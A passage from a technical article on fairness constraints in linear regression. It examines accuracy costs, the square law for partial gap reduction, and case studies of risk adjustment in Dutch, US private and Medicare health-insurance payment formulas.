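For yes-or-no outcomes, the ridge version did better than the group-blind method on census incomes and COMPAS at caps up to 0.05. The two did equally well on a bank's marketing data, which had only one sensitive attribute.

Scutari's R package fairml implements all three methods. The user supplies the outcome, the predictors, the sensitive attributes and a cap between 0 and 1, and the package finds the penalty. It also accepts other definitions of fairness in place of the cap, and extends the ridge version to outcomes that are counts or survival times.

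In Scutari's example, a model of 1990 incomes with gender, age and race as sensitive attributes and a cap of 0.05, the coefficient for women is −0.19. Because the predictors in this model are residuals, this is the gap that remains between the average predictions for women and men of the same age and race. A reader used to ordinary regression could mistake it for the difference between a woman and a man with the same education and health. To compare two people with the same recorded features, the user has to convert the model back to the original predictors. In the invented population, this conversion turned a coefficient of 0 into −8.

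## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

In the invented population, balanced residuals costs almost no accuracy, while equal means costs nearly all of it.

| Model | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware OLS (residuals already balanced) | 41 | 0.59 |
| Group-blind OLS | 44 | 0.56 |
| Group-blind, balanced residuals | 45.5 | 0.545 |
| Group-aware, equal means | 90 | 0.10 |
| Group-blind, equal means | 98 | 0.02 |

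The accuracy losses under equal means are extreme because the groups' average outcomes are so far apart. They differ by 14, or 1.4 times the outcome's overall standard deviation. With two groups of equal size and a group-aware model, requiring equal means would lower R² by 0.25 if the gap were one standard deviation, by about 0.06 if it were half of one, and by only 0.01 if it were a fifth.

### Half the gap for a quarter of the price

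Closing the prediction gap completely, as equal means requires, raises average squared error by 54 for the group-blind model and 49 for the group-aware one. By the earlier error formulas, removing a fraction f of the gap raises each model's error by f² times its full increase.

| Share of gap removed | Share of full price | R², group-blind | R², group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
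| 10% | 1% | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.123 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.020 | 0.100 |

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) derived the same law for full demographic parity in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, where models can be any function of the features and the group. Their measure of unfairness compares the groups' predictions percentile by percentile and averages the squared differences. If a modeller allows a share α of the original unfairness to remain, the most accurate prediction for each person is a weighted average of the best unconstrained prediction, with weight √α, and the best fair one, with weight 1 − √α. Its extra error is (1 − √α)² times the extra error of the best fair prediction.

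Because α is a share of the squared gap, halving the gap corresponds to α = 1/4, and the formula gives a quarter of the accuracy lost by closing the gap completely, as in the table. Chzhen and Schreuder's example is α = 1/2, which gives only about 8.5% of that loss but shrinks the gap by just 29%. A reader who took "half the unfairness" to mean half the gap would underestimate the loss by a factor of about three.

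Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They simulated samples of 2,000 people in two equal groups and limited the distance between the groups' predictions to half its original size. On new data, this limit removed almost half the distance and added about a quarter as much error as full parity did.

In Chzhen and Schreuder's linear model, a larger sample reduces the error from estimating the coefficients but leaves the error due to the fairness condition unchanged.

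### The price in a group-aware model

For a group-aware model the full price of equal means is exactly

p(1 − p)D²,

the between-group variance of the outcome, meaning the part of its variance that comes from the difference between the two group averages. Group-aware OLS captures all of this part because it reproduces both averages. Equal means gives all of it up and keeps whatever the model explains within the groups. In the example, OLS explains 59 of the 100 units of variance, of which 49 lie between the groups and 10 within them, so the fair model explains 10.

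Requiring equal means lowers R² by the increase in average squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. This loss equals the R² from predicting the outcome with the group indicator alone, so a modeller can work it out before choosing any features. In the crime data from the first section, the outcome gap is 0.22 and the between-group variance is about 0.012. Equal means would therefore add about 0.012 to the average squared error of any group-aware linear model of the data, however many features it used.

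A theorem in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* gives the loss when the group affects the outcome only through the features. In the simplest case, the only feature averages μ higher in group A and has coefficient β. Subtracting each group's average from the feature before predicting lowers R² by p(1 − p)μ²β² divided by the variance of the outcome. Here μβ is the outcome gap D, so this agrees with the formula above.

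If the groups are equal in size and β, the feature's variance within each group and the noise variance are all 1, R² falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when μ = 2 and from 0.91 to 0.09 when μ = 6. Moving the groups further apart raises the original model's R² and lowers the fair model's, although the feature predicts differences within a group as well as before. The theorem also covers several features and groups. It assumes that the modeller knows everyone's true group, and the extra loss from estimating it is an open problem.

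### The price in a group-blind model

The full price for a group-blind model is G_OLS²/q. As an earlier section noted, p(1 − p)q is the R² from predicting group membership with the features, so the price can also be written as

p(1 − p)G_OLS² / (R² from predicting the group with the features).

In the example this is 36/(2/3) = 54. The 36 is the between-group variance of the OLS predictions, which is what the fair model would lose if it could move everyone in A down by 6 and everyone in B up by 6. But the model can only change predictions through features that identify the groups imperfectly. Dividing by 2/3 accounts for this and makes the loss 50% larger.

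Requiring equal means removes a share of the variance OLS explains equal to the squared correlation between the OLS predictions and the best linear guess of group membership. Here the predictions depend on 4x1 + 2x2 and the guess on x1 + x2, which order people almost the same way. The squared correlation is 0.96, so requiring equal means removes 54 of the 56 units of variance that group-blind OLS explains. A model that relied mostly on features unrelated to the group would lose much less.

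*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* simulates this contrast with a yes-or-no outcome and three yes-or-no features. As the fairness penalty grew, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% when the feature with the largest coefficient differed between the groups, but stayed between about 18% and 25% when that feature had the same distribution in both groups.

Equal means can never push R² on the fitted data below zero, because predicting the overall average for everyone satisfies it. That prediction violates balanced residuals when the groups' average outcomes differ, so a group-blind model with balanced residuals can have a negative R². Balanced residuals raises such a model's average squared error by the squared OLS residual gap divided by q. The increase is only 1.5 in the example because the features reveal so much about the group. Suppose each feature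 averaged just 0.47 higher in A instead of 2, and the features still left 6 points of the outcome gap unexplained. The coefficients would have to rise to about 9.4 and 7.4 to reproduce the outcome gap through such small differences. The average squared error would go from 49 to 122, well above the outcome's variance of 67, and R² would be −0.83. Equal means would add only 15 to the error. The small increase in error from balanced residuals in the opening table is therefore specific to the example's population.

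A small increase in error can also mean that the model was poor to begin with. If the features had the same averages in both groups, requiring equal means would leave a group-blind model's error at 50. It would raise the error of group-aware OLS from 41 to 50. The two fair models would make identical predictions. Anyone choosing between models with different starting points should compare their final errors.

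### Which group bears the errors?

Under equal means, the average residual is (1 − p)D in A and −pD in B, or 7 and −7 in the example. If A were 10% of the population, the common average prediction would be 1.4, and the model would on average underpredict A by 12.6 and overpredict B by 1.4.

The full increase in average squared error in a group-aware model would then be 17.6 instead of 49, but group A would account for 90% of it. The average squared error would be about 200 in A and 43 in B, compared with 41 in both groups under OLS. In the pay example, these errors lower the pay of a small group. If the small group had the lower recorded pay instead, errors of the same size would raise its pay.

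The smaller group moves more because every person counts equally in the average squared error. Chzhen and Schreuder let the modeller weight the groups differently. Weights proportional to group size move the minority towards the majority, inverse weights move the majority towards the minority, and equal weights make the groups meet halfway. With A at 10%, the common average would be 1.4 under proportional weights, 12.6 under inverse weights and 7 under equal weights.

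They also suggest that equal weights leave a salary budget unchanged. Equal weights preserve the average of the two group averages, but the budget depends on the size of each group. With this workforce, average pay would rise from 1.4 to 7, so the firm would need five times as much money.

R² can hide such effects. In the earlier insurance example, a fifth of the members have a disorder and the outcome gap is $5,000, so the between-group variance is 0.16 × 5,000², or 4 million. If individual spending had a standard deviation of $20,000, its variance would be 400 million, and requiring equal means in a group-aware model would lower R² by only 0.01. The insurer would still lose $4,000 on each member with a disorder.

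### The price of fairness on six data sets

Berk and colleagues compared trade-offs across real data sets with penalties based on pairs of people, one from each group. They took the difference between the two predictions in each pair and gave more weight to pairs with similar recorded outcomes. When the outcome is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a pair with identical outcomes has a weight of 1, a pair one standard deviation apart has a weight of 0.37, and a pair two apart has a weight of 0.02.

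Their group penalty averages the weighted differences and then squares the result, so a pair that favours A can offset one that favours B. If all pairs had the same weight, this penalty would equal the squared gap G² used for equal means. Their individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, which prevents offsetting. For yes-or-no outcomes, they added a hybrid penalty that allows offsetting only among pairs with the same outcome.

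With equal weights, group-blind OLS in the invented population has a group penalty of 144 and an individual penalty of 184. The additional 40 comes from variation in predictions within the groups. The equal-means model, 7 + x1 − x2, has a group penalty of 0 but an individual penalty of 4. The individual penalty would be 0 only if everyone received the same prediction.

Berk and colleagues defined the "price of fairness" to compare different data sets on one scale. It is the lowest error achievable with at most a share α of the original penalty, divided by the error without any fairness condition. A value of 1 means that fairness adds no error. For the group-blind model in the example, the ratio is 98/44, or 2.2, for equal means and 57.5/44, or 1.3, for halving the gap. The ratio depends on how noisy the outcome is. Adding 400 to the noise variance would lower the ratio for equal means to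 498/444, or 1.12, without changing the coefficients or the gap.

Two of the six data sets were used for linear regression: the Communities and Crime data and the prison sentences of 5,969 inmates. The others had yes-or-no outcomes and covered incomes, reoffending (COMPAS), credit card defaults in Taiwan and bar exam results. Tightening the fairness requirement reduced accuracy only a little on COMPAS and the sentencing data, but accuracy fell steadily on the crime and bar exam data. Individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than group fairness did.

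Fitting a separate model for each group barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on most of the data. The clearest exception was group fairness on the law school data, where a single model lost significantly more accuracy than separate models did for the same level of fairness. Berk and colleagues inferred that the debate over whether models may use race or gender perhaps matters less than people expect.

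Their experiments only weakly support that. Two separate models can always reproduce a single model, so they cannot fit the training data worse. Berk and colleagues explain that the benefit disappeared on held-out data because separate models overfit more, and cross-validation therefore selected a stronger ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients. The selected ridge penalty also grew with the weight on fairness.

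This probably also explains why Berk and colleagues' models approached a constant prediction on all six data sets as the fairness weight increased. The individual penalty forces that outcome, but the group penalty does not, since it is also zero for models such as 7 + x1 − x2. The accuracy losses reported for strict group fairness therefore seem to come partly from shrinkage that the criterion does not require. The penalties were also noisy, because Berk and colleagues computed them from a small random sample of pairs. On the crime data they used 454 of roughly 400,000 pairs, though they report that using more did not substantially improve the curves.

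In linear regression without a ridge term, their group penalty is the square of a weighted sum of the coefficients, so the square law applies to it as well. The accuracy-loss curves for the crime and sentencing data could then differ in height but not in shape. The different shapes in their results must come from the individual penalty, logistic regression, the ridge term and the noise in held-out data.

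Chzhen and Schreuder's experiments on the crime data suggest that the choice of model matters too. They compared a linear model with two more flexible methods, a random forest and nearest neighbours, whose predictions they adjusted percentile by percentile. The adjusted random forest had a lower error than the linear model at every level of unfairness. The linear model did better than nearest neighbours at moderately low levels of unfairness, but it could not reach very low levels because it equalises only the averages.

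### Does error against biased outcomes overstate the cost?

All these losses of accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out that accuracy in this literature often means only agreement with the recorded labels. If the records favour one group, a model that removes the favouritism matches them less closely, so its measured error goes up even when its predictions have become more accurate. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for this reason.

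In the example, suppose the outcome is pay, and favouritism has raised everyone's pay in A and lowered everyone's pay in B by the same amount. Justified pay is what each person would earn without favouritism, and the justified gap is the pay gap that would remain between the groups. The table gives each model's average squared error against justified pay.

| Justified gap | Group-aware OLS | Group-aware, equal means | Group-blind OLS | Group-blind, equal means |
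|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (no favouritism) | 41 | 90 | 44 | 98 |
| 8 (6 points of favouritism) | 50 | 57 | 47 | 65 |
| 0 (the whole gap) | 90 | 41 | 79 | 49 |

If 6 points of the recorded 14-point gap are favouritism, requiring equal means raises the true error of the group-aware model by 7. The rise measured on the recorded data is 49, seven times as large. If the whole gap is favouritism, requiring equal means cuts the true error by more than half. The group-aware models with and without this requirement have the same true error when the justified gap is 7, half the recorded gap. For the group-blind models, this happens when the justified gap is 5, because requiring equal means also distorts the slopes on x1 and x2.

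Studies that can observe unbiased outcomes find the same kind of reversal. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) used synthetic data on decisions about people, in which each person had a biased label and a known true quality. A fair method scored worse than an unfair one on the biased labels but about equally well on the true quality, with much less discrimination. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes data on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. After training on the biased labels, fairer models were less accurate on biased test labels and more accurate on unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so ranking methods by how little accuracy they lose on biased labels can favour those that preserve the most bias.

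Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) give a more general argument in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that there are always ideal distributions of the data for which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the data at hand. But such a distribution need not describe the real world. For example, an insurer has to pay the recorded bills, whatever the reasons behind them, so a formula that mispredicts them costs it money.

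Bias in the outcomes also affects the two criteria differently. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that a classifier that accepts equal shares of two groups still does so when the labels are biased, whereas one that equalises acceptance among people labelled as qualified can fail to equalise it among those who truly are. Equal means is like the first classifier because the condition G = 0 doesn't involve the outcomes, although the most accurate coefficients that satisfy it do depend on them. Balanced residuals sets G equal to the recorded gap in outcomes, so the predictions reproduce any favouritism in that gap.

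Few data sets include unbiased outcomes, so a modeller usually cannot measure the true loss of accuracy. But the calculation in the table requires only an assumed value for the justified gap. A firm that is sure the justified gap in pay is below 5 points can conclude that equalizing mean predictions brings them closer to justified pay with either kind of model.

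## What have comparisons on health-spending data found?

The largest tests of balanced residuals on real data come from health insurance, including one that covers almost the whole Dutch population. In the three main studies, raising a group's average payment to its target lowered R² by at most half a percentage point. R² fell so little because the changes in payments were small compared with how much health spending varies from person to person. In simulations where the changes were not small relative to the variation in outcomes, the same constraints made predictions less accurate than a constant.

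### Why insurers avoid underpaid groups

Many health systems pay insurers a fixed amount per member, set in advance, an arrangement called capitation. Risk adjustment (called risk equalization in the Netherlands) raises or lowers that amount according to the spending that a regression predicts from characteristics such as age, sex and past diagnoses. In the US, one such regression sets payments for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which is a public insurance programme mainly for older people. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, put spending on these plans at more than $450 billion a year.

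Dutch insurers must accept everyone and cannot charge sicker people more, but they can still avoid a group by choosing which hospitals and doctors to contract with. Oskam (2026) explains that an insurer can decline to contract with the high-quality providers that chronically ill patients typically use, which could undermine the quality of care. According to van Kleef and colleagues, several Dutch insurers have said publicly that flaws in the payment formula discourage them from improving care for underpaid groups.

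Underpaying and overpaying insurers by the same amount may not do equal harm. An insurer that profits from people with diabetes has a reason to attract them with better care, so van Kleef and colleagues suggest that underpayment may be worse for groups with a strong preference for quality. A small loss may do no harm, because steering people away also costs money.

OLS balances the residuals of every group that has its own indicator, so the groups at risk of unbalanced residuals are those the formula does not identify.

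### A test on 16.5 million people in the Netherlands

Van Kleef and colleagues reproduced the Dutch formula for 2015, which predicts spending from 138 yes-or-no indicators and has an R² of 22.5%. They looked at two groups without an indicator. People who had used home care in the previous year made up 2.7% of the population, and the formula underpaid insurers for them by an average of €1,231 per person. People who had received physiotherapy for certain chronic conditions made up 2.4%, and the average underpayment was €922. For each group, they fitted constrained versions of the formula that removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the underpayment.

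Removing all of the underpayment lowered R² to 22.2% for home care and 22.0% for physiotherapy. The loss was larger for physiotherapy even though its underpayment was smaller. The earlier formula for this loss may explain why, because it divides the squared gap by q, which measures how well the features identify the group. Working backwards from the rounded R² figures, the 138 indicators explain very roughly a third of the variation in home-care use but only a tenth of the variation in physiotherapy use, so the payment formula has to distort payments more to raise them for physiotherapy patients.

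The money also reached people the constraint did not cover. Van Kleef and colleagues linked their data to a health survey of 14,310 people and checked ten other groups.

| Survey group | Share of population | Original formula | Home-care constraint | Physiotherapy constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health moderate or worse, by own rating | 19% | €331 too little | €118 too little | €8 too little |
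| No chronic condition | 67% | €116 too much | €32 too much | €16 too much |

The constraints favour people with certain diagnoses, who are often in poor health generally, so the extra money goes to people with many kinds of illness.

The extra money also goes to people whose original payments were already right on average. When the constraint removed the whole home-care underpayment, the formula overpaid people in the 15 diagnosis groups by up to €1,280 each and underpaid the 91% of the population outside those groups by up to €40.

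To weigh these effects against each other, van Kleef and colleagues divided the population into 64 groups by home-care use, physiotherapy use and diagnosis. They raised each group's average over- or underpayment to a power between 1 and 2, so that large errors could count for more, and added up the results, weighted by group size. The total was lowest when a constraint removed about 60% to 80% of the underpayment. Beyond that, the new errors for the diagnosis groups outweighed further gains. With the home-care underpayment already reduced by 80%, adding a constraint that cut the physiotherapy underpayment by 20% lowered the total by slightly more than 1%, but increasing that cut to 40% raised the total again.

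The best percentage depends on which groups go into the score, and van Kleef and colleagues chose their groups to illustrate the method. The preference for a partial correction probably holds more widely, because removing the first part of a gap always adds the least error elsewhere.

Their constraint uses only the group's average spending and its average on each indicator, so a regulator can estimate these averages from a survey without knowing who in the country belongs to the group.

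The Netherlands has since adopted the method. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Herziening Zorgstelsel* (2023), the health minister told the lower house of parliament that he intended to use constrained regression from 2024. The constraint separates healthy from unhealthy people by their use of medicines over several years. In tests, it roughly halved the overpayment for people who choose a voluntary deductible, and insurance policies with relatively healthy members no longer received too much on average. The main drawback, in the minister's view, was that average errors would no longer be zero for groups already in the formula, such as age bands. Any predictable profit or loss can in theory encourage selection. A year later, his successor kept the constraint for 2025 and reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Herziening Zorgstelsel* (2024) that none of the alternatives tested was a notable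 improvement.

### Six methods on American spending data

Zink and Rose compared constraints with penalties on a random sample of 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 with private or employer insurance. Each model predicted a person's spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 health conditions recorded in 2015. They focused on people with a mental health or substance use disorder, who made up 13.8% of the sample. Annual spending averaged $11,520 per person in this group, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Zink and Rose measured all results by fivefold cross-validation, so each prediction came from a model fitted to other people.

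Besides OLS, the researchers tested five methods described earlier: a constraint on the group's average residual, a weighted version that removes only part of the underpayment, the covariance constraint, the squared penalty on the residual gap, and the signed penalty on the underpayment. The table gives the fairest result they found for each method.

| Method | R² | Average underpayment of the group | Residual gap |
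|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 12.9% | $1,872 | $2,165 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 30,000 | 12.8% | $1,208 | $1,396 |
| Weighted constraint, 80% of the correction | 12.6% | $411 | $473 |
| Signed penalty, λ = 10,000 | 12.5% | $232 | $266 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | $46 | $50 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | $46 | $50 |

The two full constraints removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² from 12.9% to 12.4%. Overpayment for everyone else fell from $293 to $4. Zink and Rose suggest that policymakers may find this loss of accuracy tolerable. That seems reasonable, because an insurer that loses $1,872 on a typical member of a group has a strong reason to avoid the group, whereas the small drop in R² gives people little reason to act differently.

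The coefficients changed far more than R² did. The largest relative increase was for schizophrenia, whose coefficient rose 180% from its OLS value. Relative decreases were much smaller.

The increase is so large because the formula's condition indicators identify only 2.6% of the sample as having a mental health or substance use disorder, while 13.8% are in the group the formula is meant to help. If all the extra money went through those indicators, raising the group's average payment by $1,872 would take about $9,900 for each person identified. The true figure is lower because some of the money went through other conditions. Even so, a formula can now pay an insurer far more than the expected cost of a member with schizophrenia and still too little for a member whose disorder has no indicator. Zink and Rose warn that coefficients that do not reflect costs can affect how insurers design their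 plans.

### Did the constraints beat the penalties?

In the table, both full constraints are fairer than either penalty. Zink and Rose also report that their best signed penalty improved on their best squared penalty by 81%, measured by the underpayment. But an earlier section showed that, for a single gap, a constraint and a penalty should lead to the same models. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, apply the earlier formulas to the published results. They suggest that the differences come from the weights Zink and Rose tried.

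Under a squared penalty with weight λ, the residual gap is the OLS gap divided by 1 + cλ, where the constant c depends on the data. A weight of 30,000, the largest that Zink and Rose tried, reduced the gap from $2,165 to $1,396. That is a division by 1.55, so cλ was 0.55. Reducing the gap to $50, as the constraints did, would require dividing it by 43.3. cλ would then have to be 42.3, or 77 times as large, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.3 million.

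The formula fits their other results well. At weights of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, it gives underpayments of $1,715, $1,582 and $1,369, while their graph shows $1,713, $1,580 and $1,369. The figure of 2.3 million is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the formula describes the data used for fitting, while the last $50 is an error on people outside that data.

The signed penalty should move the average payment by the same amount for each unit of weight. A weight of 10,000 raised it by $1,640. At that rate, weights of 20,000 and 30,000 should produce overpayments of $1,408 and $3,048, and the graph shows $1,409 and $3,049. Zink and Rose describe these two results as extremely poor, but the underpayment reaches zero at a weight of about 11,400, and any higher weight produces an overpayment. A search between 10,000 and 20,000 would have found a weight that gave a fit as fair as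 the constrained fits.

One point on the graph is off this line. Its label gives an underpayment of $560 for a weight of 5,000, but the line gives $1,052 at that weight. The line passes through $560 at exactly 8,000, so the label may be wrong.

If the methods differ only in how much of the gap they remove, the square law should also predict each method's R². The squared penalty removed 36% of what the full constraints removed, the weighted constraint 80% and the signed penalty 90%. Multiplying the squares of these shares by the full loss of 0.5 points gives each method's predicted loss, and the resulting R² values of 12.8%, 12.6% and 12.5% match those reported. All five alternatives to OLS are points on one curve, and a modeller could have reached any of those points with any of the methods.

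Zink and Rose set the covariance constraint to allow 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the OLS covariance, which should have left the same percentage of the gap, but all four versions removed nearly all of it. This is probably because the constraint is missing a division by the number of people. As printed, it limits a total over everyone to a fraction of a per-person average. With 80,000 people in each fit, even the loosest version would allow a residual gap of only about two cents.

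The signed penalty's scale is similarly puzzling. With spending in dollars, a weight of 10,000 in Zink and Rose's printed formula would raise the average payment by about seven cents, not $1,640. The numbers agree if the software first divided spending by its standard deviation and that standard deviation was about $24,000. The paper does not mention this step, but the loss in R² independently implies a standard deviation of roughly $25,000. A modeller who applied the published weight to spending in dollars would probably get a model almost identical to OLS and might conclude that the method doesn't work.

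Zink and Rose suggest setting this weight to one tenth of the sample size as a general guideline. That setting removed 88% of the underpayment in the spending data but only about 14% in one of their simulations. For a single group, it is simpler to choose the gap and compute the coefficients from the constraint formula. The formula is also much faster than the general-purpose solver they used, which took seven hours on 100,000 people and three days on a million.

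### Simulations in which the constraints failed

Zink and Rose also simulated a population of 100,000 people and drew 500 samples of 1,000 and 500 samples of 10,000 from it. They fitted regressions with the wrong form, for instance ones that left out relevant variables or interactions. The group they tried to help made up 6% of the population. The full constraints often did badly in these simulations. With samples of 10,000, the average constraint lowered R² as follows.

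| Simulated setting | R², OLS | R², average constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Complex outcome, relevant variables missing | 11% | −8% |
| Simpler outcome, irrelevant variables added | 57% | −31% |
| Simpler outcome, relevant variables missing | 44% | −638% |

All three constrained fits were less accurate than predicting the overall average for everyone, but the constraint brought the group's average underprediction to within about 1 of zero.

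The size of the residual gap explains the failures better than the wrong form of the regressions, which is the reason Zink and Rose give. The regressions do have the wrong form, but the spending formula surely does too, and there the constraint reduced R² only slightly. In the setting with the simpler outcome and no missing variables, membership in the group directly adds an average of 35 to the outcome, and about 70 more for those who also belong to another group. A regression without the group indicator misses most of this, and its residual gap is 46. The outcome's standard deviation, calculated from the published recipe, is only about 24. OLS therefore leaves a gap of almost two standard deviations, while the gap of $2,165 in the spending data is less than a tenth of one. The formula for the loss in R² predicts an R² of about −33% for the constrained fit in this setting, close to the −31%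 that Zink and Rose found.

In the same setting, partial constraints that removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the gap gave R² values of 53.1%, 42.6%, 25.0% and 0.4%. These values match the square law to the last digit.

Zink and Rose single out the signed penalty for performing well in the simulations. They compared only methods that lost no more than a tenth of the OLS model's R², a limit that excludes any method that closes a large gap. In the setting just described, OLS predicts 70% of the group's average outcome, and the fairest method within this limit predicts 76%. The signed penalty met the limit because its weights were too small to change the model much. With a gap this large, no group-blind linear model with these features can be both balanced and accurate, so the modeller needs better features or the group indicator itself, not a better penalty.

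### Medicare and payments above recorded spending

Unlike the Dutch and American studies above, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) do not treat recorded spending as the right target. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, they argue that some racial and ethnic groups spend less than they should because they have worse access to care, so a formula that matches their recorded spending would preserve the disadvantage.

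One study used 2018 records to predict 2019 spending for 4,398,035 people aged 65 or older in traditional Medicare. Its baseline formula approximates the official one. It uses age, sex, 86 health conditions, county and whether the person first qualified for Medicare through a disability, but not race or ethnicity.

To set "fair spending" targets, Reitsma and colleagues fitted a separate regression to non-Hispanic White people only and used it to predict spending for the other groups. The predictions estimate what people in those groups would spend if they had the same access to care as White people of the same age, sex, county, number of diagnosed conditions and disability history. An alternative set of targets, modelled on the bonus that Medicare pays to highly rated plans, adds 5% of average spending, or $417 a person.

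The payments in the table follow from the averages they report.

| Group | Recorded spending | Baseline payment | Extra to reach the access-based target | Payment at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | $8,595 | $300 | $8,895 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $7,381 | $604 | $7,985 |
| Black | $7,734 | $8,425 | $518 | $8,943 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | $7,638 | $513 | $8,151 |
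| Non-Hispanic White | $8,557 | $8,428 | – | – |

The baseline formula comes within $3 of equal means for Black and non-Hispanic White people. It pays insurers $691 more than recorded spending for the average Black member. Balanced residuals would remove that $691, whereas the access-based target would add another $518. The same algebra can easily impose any of the three policies, but they differ in whether they raise or lower the payment.

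The case for the higher target assumes that the remaining difference in spending reflects a lack of access. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate access from differences in health that the diagnoses miss. For example, Reitsma and colleagues note that if doctors underdiagnose illness in minority groups, the regression treats those people as healthier than they are, and the targets are too low. They present the targets as a test of the method and leave the choice of real ones to broad consultation and further research.

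Researchers compared two ways of reaching the targets. Constrained regression changes the coefficients so that the average payment for each of the four minority groups is on target and total spending stays the same. Adjustment after fitting keeps the baseline formula, but adds a flat amount for every member of a minority group and subtracts a flat amount for every non-Hispanic White member. For the access-based targets, the subtraction is about $68 per person.

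| Method | R², access-based target | R², 5% target | Mean absolute error, access-based target | Mean absolute error, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline formula | 12.7% | 12.7% | $8,359 | $8,359 |
| Constrained regression | 12.6% | 12.7% | $8,380 | $8,374 |
| Adjustment after fitting | 12.7% | 12.7% | $8,367 | $8,366 |

As the earlier comparison of group-aware and group-blind models would suggest, adjustment after fitting is slightly more accurate, because it moves each group's average without distorting the other coefficients. Neither method could have lowered R² by much. Spending has a standard deviation of $18,581, so flat adjustments of this size should lower R² by about 0.05 percentage points. The nearly unchanged fit is therefore good evidence that meeting the targets reduces accuracy very little, but the fit would change just as little if the targets were wrong by several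 hundred dollars.

The methods differ more in who receives the money. Adjustment after fitting gives the same amount to every member of a minority group and nothing to anyone else. It pays insurers different amounts for two people with identical health records but different races, so it fails the twin test. Constrained regression raises payments for conditions more common in the minority groups and lowers them for other conditions, with a median change of −$14 per condition. Anyone with one of the favoured conditions benefits, whatever their race. People in Medicare's small "other" category had no target of their own, but the payment changes for their conditions followed a similar pattern.

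Reitsma and colleagues also sorted counties by an index of socioeconomic disadvantage and found that payments in the more disadvantaged counties were generally higher under constrained regression than under adjustment after fitting, across racial and ethnic groups. They attribute this wider benefit to social conditions that concentrate certain illnesses in marginalised groups. The county indicators in the formula may also contribute, since the constraint can raise payments for a whole county where many members of a minority group live.

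Reitsma and colleagues prefer this broader effect for reducing health disparities in general, and it suits a policy aimed at all kinds of disadvantage. But if the aim is to compensate particular groups for poor access, much of the money may be paid for other people, because the insurer receives little or nothing extra for a member of a minority group who has none of the favoured conditions. Under either method the payment goes to the insurer, and the study did not test how insurers would respond or whether members would receive more care. Reitsma and colleagues therefore call for a system to ensure that insurers use the additional payments to address the causes of the disparities.

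## What happens when many groups or subgroups must be balanced at once?

The Medicare formula could match four group averages at once because it had coefficients for 86 health conditions and many counties to adjust. Each average that a group-blind model has to match uses up one of its free slopes, and a model with few features soon has none left. Modellers reach this limit fastest when they divide people into subgroups of comparable members, as Calders and colleagues did to allow for gaps that are partly justified.

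### Equal means among comparable people

Suppose the firm in the pay example accepts experience (x1) as a reason for higher pay but not the manager's rating (x2). The stratified method then has four steps.

1. List the explanatory features, meaning those accepted as legitimate reasons for a difference.
2. Estimate each person's propensity score from these features, usually with logistic regression.
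3. Sort people by score and cut the list into equal parts, called strata. According to Ogura and Takeda, Calders and colleagues used five.
4. Fit one set of coefficients for everyone, but require equal means (or balanced residuals) inside each stratum.

With a propensity score, the modeller does not have to compare people on every explanatory feature separately. Ten yes-or-no features alone would create 1,024 combinations, many with members of only one group. Among people with the same propensity score, the explanatory features have the same distribution in both groups, so they cannot explain a gap that remains between the groups there.

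Five strata give five linear constraints. Let each row of a matrix C hold the feature gap in one stratum, and let t list the targets, which are zeros for equal means and the strata's outcome gaps for balanced residuals. The derivation for a single constraint carries over, with one multiplier per row:

β = β_OLS − S^-1 C'(C S^-1 C')^-1 (Cβ_OLS − t).

The matrix C S^-1 C' takes the place of q, and the rise in average squared error is

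(Cβ_OLS − t)'(C S^-1 C')^-1 (Cβ_OLS − t).

Both formulas use the inverse of C S^-1 C', which exists only if no row of C is a linear combination of the others. C therefore can't have more rows than there are slopes.

### How the constraints use up the slopes

Assume that experience follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group of the invented population. Since experience is the only accepted explanation, the strata are simply bands of experience. In every band, A's average rating is 2 higher than B's. A's average experience is also slightly higher, because members of A cluster towards the top of each band. That gap is 0.36 in the lowest and highest fifths and about 0.12 or a little less in the three between. Equal means therefore requires both

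0.36β1 + 2β2 = 0 and 0.12β1 + 2β2 = 0.

Only β1 = β2 = 0 satisfies the two equations, so the model predicts 7 for everyone.

| Condition | β1, β2 | Gap G | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, no strata | 1, −1 | 0 | 98 |
| Equal means in two strata | 4.55, −1.73 | 5.6 | 68.4 |
| Equal means in five strata | 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Squared penalty in five strata | 4.64, −0.39 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
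| Equal means at every level of experience | 5, 0 | 10 | 50 |

Under equal means, as many independent constraints as slopes force every slope to zero, however many people are in the data. The example with two strata can keep a nonzero slope only because it is symmetric, so both halves give the same equation.

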